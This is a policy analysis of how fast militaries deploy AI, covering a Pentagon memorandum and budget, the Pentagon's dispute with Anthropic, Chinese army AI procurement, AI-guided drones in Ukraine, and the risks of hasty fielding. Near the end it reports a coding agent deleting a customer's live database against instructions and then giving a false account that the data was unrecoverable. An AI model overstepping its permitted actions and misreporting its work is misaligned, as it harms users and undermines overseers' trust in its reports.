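The clearest order requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion". The rule limits one part of the fielding lag, the wait for access. It applies to publicly released models, which China can also study from the day they appear, and does not help with a model like Mythos, which Anthropic never released to the general public.

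A second order created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. That includes many of the Pentagon's rules on testing, security approval, contracting and hiring. Hegseth listed all four areas among the possible "blockers" and told officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

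Hegseth also changed how the Pentagon measures success. The AI office must report "deployment velocity" and cycle times for its leading projects every month, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Usage is easier to measure than effect, so a manager who wants to keep a budget has a reason to give a tool to as many people as possible. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

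Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the effort. Each had six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users. The last column of the table shows whether each is classed as deployment or development.

| Project | Purpose | Deployment or development |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test ways of fighting with and against AI | Deployment |
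| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning to strikes | Mostly deployment |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of combat | Both, since a simulation can train software as well as people |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Deployment |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for three million staff | Deployment |
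| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | Deployment |

Agent Network and Enterprise Agents involve some development in the everyday sense, because engineers have to build the agents. But Hegseth did not ask any of the seven projects to train a general model that could compete with the best commercial ones. He left that to industry and planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors were putting into AI. For him, using AI hardly competed with researching it, because companies would do the research anyway and the Pentagon only had to keep up with them.

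### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* put the total at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for ships and boats, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. This breakdown doesn't show how much was for research.

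The request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, was far larger and is easier to break down. It sought $102.5 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The table shows the amount in each account, in billions of dollars.

| Item | Research | Procurement | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
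| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | – | – | 53.6 |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | – | 33.7 | 12.3 | 46.0 |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | – | – | 2.4 |
| Pace-setting projects (additional money) | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 56.5 | 33.7 | 12.3 | 102.5 |

The Pentagon classes 55 per cent of the request as research, but much of that money is for deployment. It put all of Drone Dominance into a single research line, although the programme includes $16.9 billion to buy drones and other uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones, and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. These three items, which are mostly deployment, make up two-thirds of the programme. Counting everything else in the research column as development gives about $21 billion, a fifth of the whole request. Even that overstates development, since $13.5 billion of it is for getting supplies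 through under attack.

The $46 billion for infrastructure is harder to classify. The largest part, $29.5 billion, would fund an "AI Arsenal" of high-security data centres and the chips and supercomputers to fill them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon wants these centres to replace scattered clusters of chips that it bought piecemeal. Another $4.2 billion would go to a budget line that received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

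Most of this capacity would presumably run models for commanders and analysts, but the plan also mentions a "strategic training core". If that means training AI, the Pentagon would have to decide how to split its chips between running models and research, a decision it now mostly leaves to companies. The sum is also large enough for the laboratories to notice, at five times what the White House approved for the spy agencies' chips and nearly 5 per cent of what companies were on course to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026, though the Pentagon would spend it over several years.

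The Army's science and technology budget, which funds early-stage research, would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, MeriTalk reported, while the Army's total budget would grow by almost a quarter. The cut covers all kinds of technology and may have little to do with AI, but it is consistent with a department that expects industry to do the research and wants equipment soon.

### What Congress was willing to pay

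The entire $102.5 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. A 2025 reconciliation law had already provided about $152 billion for national defence, and Hegseth named that law in his memorandum as a source of money for his plans. The Pentagon's budget chief, Jules Hurst, said the department wanted the second bill for one-time increases and for more flexibility about when to spend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

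The Pentagon wanted $350 billion from the second bill, partly for AI and autonomy, but the bill never came close to that amount. In July, House Republicans were considering $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which defence hawks thought far too little (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller bill would have to fill the hole that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). A few days later, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said that Congress was "out of time" (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

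Senators tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an extra $3 billion for the group that runs Drone Dominance, less than 6 per cent of what the Pentagon had sought for that programme. This was only a draft, and in November the Pentagon was still operating under a stopgap law, which normally keeps spending at the previous year's level and bars new programmes. Some projects continued. The head office of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, told reporters that it was working with money from the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), but a data-centre programme with no such money could not do this.

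In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the department would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons", the few very expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous weapons (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). He did not propose giving up better AI.

### What reached the armed forces

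The fastest progress was in software. The Pentagon integrated a version of Gemini in four days, well within the 30-day limit, though Google had already done the hard work of building the model and the Pentagon already had a platform for it. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Progress on those networks was slower, partly because the agencies lacked suitable chips in secure buildings. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon renamed in autumn 2026, was responsible for meeting the 30-day limit.

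Maven is the best-known case of AI in combat. It began in 2017 as a project to build software that could identify objects in drone footage. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines images and reports from many sources, suggests targets and helps officers choose weapons. American forces used it in the war with Iran, in which they struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

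The figure doesn't measure how much Maven contributed to that pace. Planners list many fixed targets, such as air bases and radar stations, years before a war, so finding them again doesn't require AI. American forces also struck thousands of targets within weeks when they invaded Iraq in 2003, without anything like Maven. Measuring the system's effect would require data on how long officers took to approve a target with and without it, how many more moving targets they found with it, and how often they were wrong.

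The supply of weapons may have mattered more than the supply of targets. Looking back on the operations of 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "insufficient depth" of American munitions stocks. A military short of missiles gains little from finding more targets, though it may gain from choosing them better.

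Maven also cannot be a result of the January memorandum. The war began about seven weeks after Hegseth signed it, and by then Maven was almost nine years old. If Maven did help, its history supports starting early and improving a system over many years, which does not require waiving rules at the last moment.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his memorandum, Hegseth demanded the latest models, but he also wanted them free of "usage policy constraints" and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic made some of the best models but would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon had to give up one demand or the other.

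After Anthropic refused to change its terms, the Pentagon gave up the company's model and began to move its work to other companies. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued in March 2026.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's limits created unacceptable uncertainty for operations (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). Commanders need to know during an operation that a tool will work, and the Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier that might object to a lawful use. Anthropic argued that it was entitled to set terms for its own product and that the government was punishing it for doing so.

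Anthropic won the first major ruling. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

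On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk designation, though one judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The conservative legal blogger Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, sees the central point as the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Appeals from California go to a different court, so this decision did not overturn Lin's earlier ruling in Anthropic's favor.

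The dispute with Anthropic suggests that rivalry with China is not the only influence on military AI deployment. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, in a year when it was also fighting a war. If officials had cared only about staying ahead, they would have kept a leading model on almost any terms.

Yet the NSA, which is part of the same department, kept using Mythos with the permission of the White House chief of staff. In this context, an unnamed former official described shutting the model off as "unilateral disarmament". The decision to make an exception is better evidence than this remark, which comes from one person and is an argument as much as a description.

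The most likely reason for the difference is how easily each user could replace the model. An officer who uses AI to summarise reports can easily switch from Anthropic's model to Google's or OpenAI's, and the agreements with eight companies gave the Pentagon plenty of choice. The NSA would have had more trouble replacing Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking and ran on older chips the agency already had. The ban therefore held where the model was easy to replace but not at the NSA, which is what one would expect if the race was a real pressure but not the only one.

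The Pentagon could answer that dropping Anthropic was a sensible move in a race, because replacing a supplier in peacetime is less disruptive than losing it in a crisis. It may be worth using a slightly worse model for a few months to get one that will always be available. This is a reasonable defence of ending the contract, but a poor one of telling contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic, because that would not make any military system more reliable unless the company was dangerous.

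### Other reasons for the haste

War explains only part of the speed-up. Hegseth signed the memorandum before the Iran war began, and the Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy the year before. War probably increased demand for drones and for defences against them, and the Senate committee lists slow buying of new technology among the weaknesses that the operations of 2026 exposed. But the war also used up money. Rogers wanted to spend whatever a smaller reconciliation bill provided on the costs of Venezuela and Iran, which would have left less for AI.

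Another possibility is that the Pentagon was late to adopt AI and is now catching up. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael has said the department historically deployed too little AI. On this view, its three million employees should have had modern software years ago and would benefit from it regardless of competition with China. This explanation fits GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents well, because processing invoices faster is useful even without a rival, but it fits autonomous weapons less well, because their value depends on whom they might have to fight.

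Officials also have interests of their own. The memorandum gave the AI office a claim on other offices' data and brought its leading projects to the deputy secretary's attention every month. Money from a reconciliation bill would also have been convenient. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law funded many broad purposes without the usual line-by-line explanation of defence spending. Any department would like more money with fewer conditions, so the size of the 2027 request does not by itself show how much the Pentagon fears China.

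AI companies also stand to gain, and they are close to the decision-makers. The AI office's chief, Cameron Stanley, and much of his team came from the private sector, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and Hegseth introduced them in a speech to industry at SpaceX. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, also founded the company behind Grok, one of the models the Pentagon planned to put on its networks. The 30-day rule gives every such supplier a customer for each new release. None of this shows that a company caused a particular decision, and the treatment of Anthropic shows that even a leading AI company could fail to get its way. Lobbying may affect who gets the contracts more than how fast the Pentagon moves.

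The influence of domestic politics is clearer. In the same memorandum, Hegseth declared that diversity programmes and "social ideology" had no place in the department, barred models with ideological "tuning" and made a model's objectivity another primary criterion for buying it. This rule could keep biased models from misleading analysts, but it also gives the Pentagon fewer models to choose from, as the rule on usage limits does. An official who wanted only speed would have added neither. Lin's finding of retaliation also suggests that politics played a part, although the appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon.

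Competition with China explains Congress's actions least well. Legislators of both parties talk about that competition, and the Senate committee named China first among the adversaries that its bill was meant to deter. But Congress let the fiscal year begin without the AI data centres that the Pentagon called essential. Legislators may have doubted that the United States was about to lose its lead, or they may only have disliked how the administration wanted to pay for the data centres.

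Officials who want funding have good reason to mention China whether or not China is their motive, so their statements about the race are weak evidence of why they act. The exception for Mythos is stronger evidence, because to keep one model in use, the White House had to let a Pentagon agency rely on a company that the Pentagon was calling a security risk in court.

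## What do states that are behind, or at war, have reason to do?

China, Ukraine and Russia all have reasons to deploy AI early, even though they can't argue, as American officials can, that they have a lead that may soon vanish. China's best models are several months behind. Ukraine and Russia care less about who has the best model than about which weapons work this month.

### When an adequate model is enough

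A state with a worse model can get more out of AI than the leader if it uses its model more widely. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability grows at g = 1, as in the switching-date model. The follower's model is then 61 per cent as capable as the leader's. If the follower has given its model to all its headquarters and the leader has reached only half of its own, the follower is ahead by 0.61 to 0.5. At g = 4 the follower's model is only 14 per cent as capable, and the same deployment leaves the follower behind by 0.14 to 0.5.

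The follower does better at tasks where extra capability adds little. If benefits grow with the square root of capability, as they may for summarising reports, the follower gets 0.78 at g = 1 and 0.37 at g = 4.

AI models may be little help with hacking until they reach a certain level of ability, so a state that is behind may gain nothing for a while and then a great deal. The think tank CNAS (2026) therefore recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. A congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee argues that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in fields such as cybersecurity. It cites GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which roughly caught up with Mythos Preview after five months. That gap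 is only slightly shorter than six months, but a model that far behind the frontier can now do serious damage.

A state has more reason to try to build the most advanced AI if it expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, because good civilian software would not make up for losing that advantage to a rival. Chinese policymakers do not seem to be planning around that expectation. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told Congress that their goal is to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, not to build artificial general intelligence. Chan was describing government policy, and Chinese laboratories may have other goals.

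### What the Chinese army has asked for

Chinese military doctrine gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) its own reasons to deploy AI. The doctrine describes modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI). The PLA is now working on the last two together. It wants to collect huge amounts of data and use AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's communications, sensors and command systems.

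*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's military published to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The military also wants software that advises commanders, partly to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers, a motive it would have even if the United States were not ahead.

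Later requests name particular language models. Some examples in the table come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and others come from the congressional report described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the army wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
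| March 2025 | A simulated network for practising "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Help with writing software and building agents, without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |

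The army can do all this without a contract like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, because many Chinese models are open-weight. Once a unit runs one on an isolated network, the developer cannot switch it off or object to how the unit uses it.

These documents show what the army wants to buy, but not what its units use, and they leave out classified purchases. The army published them largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, so small experiments probably make up a larger share of them than of its total spending. The House committees found no live operation that used DeepSeek, but they reported several visits to Zhipu by people linked to a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit, the latest in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

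DeepSeek became the best-known name in these requests in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The documents appeared on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. Some units were already running pilots, and a senior designer of fighter aircraft said his team used DeepSeek for research.

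Researchers at Chinese military institutions disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. Supporters claim that the models need much less computing power than American ones and can run on drones. Others warn that their answers can be slow or hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, that the tests were small, and that the models sometimes assign targets too aggressively. Experts at an army academy think the R1 model is too big for small drones and prefer V3, which they call more compact. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, which casts some doubt on the research. Only much smaller models derived from them could fit on a drone.

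The three-to-six-month timelines are some evidence of how fast China fields AI, a figure missing from estimates of the American window of advantage. If Chinese units had a working tool six months after asking for it, the fielding lag would be about as long as the American lead. But a unit can take another year to learn to use software that its supplier delivered on time. Hvylya quotes Probasco and colleagues' judgement that the army is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". The documents support that judgement about what the army is trying to do, but they don't show how well it succeeds.

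### Chip scarcity as a test

A country with plenty of chips can train new models and use existing ones at the same time. China has far fewer chips than the United States, so how it divides them between training and use should show which it values more.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concluded that Chinese chips still fall short of the Chinese army's needs and attributed the "considerable" shortage of computing power mainly to the export controls, according to 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*. Smuggling has probably eased the shortage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon thought smugglers had likely supplied American chips to companies including DeepSeek and Huawei.

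The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 then targeted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in countries such as Malaysia. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The same week, Nvidia said it would stop shipping even its permitted Hopper chips to China.

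Chinese developers have responded partly by using different chips for training and inference. McFaul and Bresnick report that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more Chinese chips for inference. The companies may be saving their best chips for training, but neither has given that reason, and Beijing has also been pressing developers to use fewer foreign chips. The division is not strict, since Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

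Publishing weights also saves chips. Airbnb runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, so Alibaba's model reaches American customers without using chips in China. But Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for it. The House committees found that state investment and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

The Chinese army's public requests for AI chips are small. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. If 500 of them had each asked for 16 H100s, the total would have been 8,000. China probably had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, if its share of the world's chips in operation matched its roughly 10 per cent share of new compute since 2022. The requests would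 then equal about half a per cent of China's compute. This estimate is a guess and covers only public requests, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge the scale of the army's use.

Chip scarcity is therefore a weak test of what China's government values, because most military use seems to need so few chips that the army can have them without noticeably slowing a laboratory. Companies with millions of customers face a harder choice between using chips for training models and for running them.

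The USCC found that organisations linked to the Chinese military repeatedly sought Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025, for work including cybersecurity and nuclear simulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese army "simply can't rely" on American chips. Many of the army's requests specify Chinese technology, and one of its larger DeepSeek-related suppliers builds servers mainly around Huawei's chips. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters found demand for Huawei's chips among organisations linked to the army but could not confirm a claim that military suppliers were shifting to them.

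Chinese military researchers have also found a way to use fewer chips. For *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. According to the summary in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), the researchers used answers from American models to train small, specialised ones that run on local computers. This method, called distillation, saves compute because small models need less of it to train and to run.

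The remote-access rule probably affects research more than military use, because a Chinese company can train a commercial model in Malaysia, but an army would be reckless to run secret work there. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

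Slower research could make China deploy sooner. If releases come half as often and each brings the same improvement, g falls by half. In the earlier model of deployment as insurance, a state that sees a 39 per cent chance of war within a year (h = 0.5) may have reason to do more research first when g = 1, but it should deploy at once when g = 0.5. No Chinese official is known to have reasoned this way, and few governments think war is that likely. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because an army gains less by holding out for a better AI model when the wait is longer.

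Export controls also directly limit deployment when a task, such as a large search for software flaws, needs many chips. If the controls work, they should push the Chinese army towards uses that need little compute.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine and Russia

A state at war benefits immediately from any system that works, and it learns within days whether a system works. Ukraine and Russia have both used their war to develop AI for finding targets and guiding drones, which doesn't require a frontier model.

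An operator normally steers an attack drone by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal. Jamming works best near the target, where the enemy's transmitters are closest. A drone with a processor on board can recognise the target in its camera image and steer itself the rest of the way. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, carries small Nvidia Jetson computers for this purpose, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

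Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has shortened development cycles from years to months, though neither side has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm. Shorter cycles matter because improvements compound. If each cycle makes a drone 20 per cent more effective, an army with two-year cycles gains 20 per cent in two years, while an army with three-month cycles completes eight cycles and makes its drones 4.3 times as effective. Real improvements are smaller because the enemy is adapting too.

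Onboard guidance counters jamming, but the other side can respond with decoys, camouflage, nets or guns. Whether that is a reason to hold a new system back depends on whether the response would also defeat the system's successor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 10,000 drones a month and 20 per cent hit. New guidance raises the rate to 50 per cent for three months, until the enemy finds an answer, bringing 9,000 extra hits. Better guidance, ready in six months, would raise the rate to 60 per cent for three months, bringing 12,000 extra hits.

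- If the enemy needs a different answer to each version, the army should use both and get 21,000 extra hits.
- If one answer defeats both, it can get 9,000 now or 12,000 later, and an army that is losing ground may well prefer the 9,000.

One-way attack drones suit early deployment because each is used only once. The next batch can carry new software, so an army that deploys today's version does not have to keep using it.

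The best-known performance figure is for Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in September 2024. The figure does not show how many of the targets were real, how many were the same vehicle seen twice, or how many of them Ukrainian forces later hit. Like the number of strikes in the Iran war, it measures activity rather than how much difference the software made.

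These drones compete with frontier research only for the data-centre chips used to train their vision models, and they need few of those. An army that retrained its model on 64 H100s for one week each month would use about 15 chips on average, roughly as many as the Chinese laboratory asked for.

Ukraine and Russia are short of factories, workers and ordinary electronics for their armies. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory at Alabuga. Engineers who can write guidance software are also scarce, and some of them could have worked in AI research. But for both countries, the realistic alternative to building an AI-guided drone is making an unguided drone or an artillery shell, rather than doing more AI research.

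### Do smaller wars speed up the larger race?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that wars such as Ukraine's make armed forces develop AI faster and spread it to others. According to the paper, this intensifies military competition between the great powers in ways that could lead them to fight each other.

Kempkey and colleagues consider the first step close to certain. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons, develop some systems together and help each other evade sanctions. Russia uses Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine, and what it learns goes into systems that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Armed forces elsewhere have moved money into drones, defences against drones and AI for command.

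Military skills can spread as well as machines. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico grew from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but Kempkey and colleagues note that this growth came before the reports, which date from 2025. They also find that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

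The second step is much less certain, and the paper calls it "genuinely open". If AI favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. If it speeds up fighting, leaders have less time to think in a crisis. Past arms races were also most dangerous between established rivals, as the United States and China are.

Several objections weaken this step. Cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, so they may favour the defender, and a state that can defend itself has less reason to strike first. Arms races do not reliably cause wars. Much of the spending on autonomous weapons might also have happened without Ukraine's example. Kempkey and colleagues therefore expect the competition to intensify but think the added risk of great-power war may be modest. Their ratings measure confidence in the direction of each effect, not its size, so an effect rated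 "close to certain" could still be small.

The war in Ukraine mostly encourages states to put resources into deployment rather than research. Armies have learned from it that cheap drones work, which is a reason to buy more of them, but they have learned little about what the next frontier model would add. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request fits this pattern, with $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and far less for research into better AI, though the Iran war and competition with China could also explain it.

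Learning from a partner's war can also reduce a state's need to deploy its own systems early. China has not fought a major war since 1979, but it can learn from Russia's experience which kinds of drone guidance survive jamming, without using or revealing its own drones. It still has to train its own troops, and Russia may not share its most embarrassing failures.

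## What can go wrong when military AI is deployed in haste?

A military AI system deployed in haste may fail in ways that more testing would have revealed. The state that deploys it learns partly from its own accidents, while an observer can learn from other states' wars, as China can study Russia's without using its own drones. Even if the system works, a rival that sees it working may expect its own position to worsen soon and act before it does.

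### Why errors come early

RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn expect errors to be most likely in the "break-in period" just after a new capability enters service. Developers have not yet seen how the system behaves in smoke or under jamming. Users don't know when to trust it, and commanders may not have decided who checks its output. Errors become rarer as developers repair faults and users gain experience.

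An armed force that always adopts the newest model may never get past the early period when users are still learning the software. Suppose a new model causes 20 extra errors in its first month, and the number halves every month after that. An office that replaces its model once a year averages 3.3 extra errors a month, but one that replaces it every three months averages 11.7. These invented numbers are pessimistic, because much of what users learn about one model also applies to the next. Still, Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models means users will spend more time with software they barely know.

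Military testers try to find faults before they cause an accident or an enemy exploits them. They check whether a system meets its specification (*developmental testing*) and give it to ordinary troops to use in realistic conditions, often with a team playing the enemy (*operational testing*). Simulating an enemy is especially important for AI. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that clever adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced systems.

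Even careful testing reveals little about rare errors. A system that fails one time in ten has a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. Testers need roughly 300 tests without a failure to conclude, with similar confidence, that a system fails less than one time in a hundred. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the Iran war. If software had proposed all of them, an error rate of 1 per cent would have meant three or four wrong targets a day.

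### The Pentagon's testers and overseers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing for the whole Pentagon. He reduced its civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the deployment of systems.

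GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025. That is nearly six for each remaining civilian position, compared with fewer than two for each filled position before. The true load is lower because military officers also work there, but the staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more of them, some in unfamiliar fields. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

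These officers warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A commander can often work around a known weakness, for example by keeping a drone away from woodland where it confuses vehicles with rocks. An undocumented weakness is worse because the commander will learn of it in combat.

The warning comes from people whose office had just lost most of its staff. GAO does not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, and it found that the changes streamlined some processes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing later partly recovered. The evidence shows that the Pentagon became less able to detect faults, but it does not show how many faults the Pentagon has missed.

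In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out about other services' practices while it built its own oversight system.

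Hegseth's drive for speed cannot explain all of this, because the council stopped meeting before he took office. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Three people could not examine them all, but the armed services and agencies are responsible for most of the checking, so the staff shortage probably harms the guidance they receive more than the checking itself. It may also slow deployment, since the Pentagon created the programme partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that people hesitate less to use systems they trust.

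### Two accidents in 2025

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when one stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. Reuters obtained video of the collision, which involved boats from the companies Saronic and BlackSea. In another test weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

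The accidents are well established, but their causes are less certain. An unnamed source told Reuters that they resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, but the pause does not establish that the company was at fault. Both accidents happened in tests, where such problems ought to appear. They would be evidence against hasty deployment only if the Navy had put the boats into service without finding and fixing the causes.

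The same month, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, and the company quickly began to separate development databases from live ones.

The agent generated a message saying that it had panicked, and many news stories repeated this as the explanation. But a model's account of its own behaviour is also generated text, and may have little to do with what happened inside the model. The agent clearly had permission to delete live data. It also generated a false message saying that Lemkin could not recover the data. An intelligence agency that lets an agent work on its networks would need to limit what the agent can change and keep records that don't depend on the agent's own reports.

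### When waiting costs more than errors

Delay also causes harm, though that harm is investigated less often. If a better defence against drones spends four more months in testing, some soldiers it would have saved will die. Supporters of rapid deployment add that field use reveals faults that tests miss, and that developers can correct software within days.

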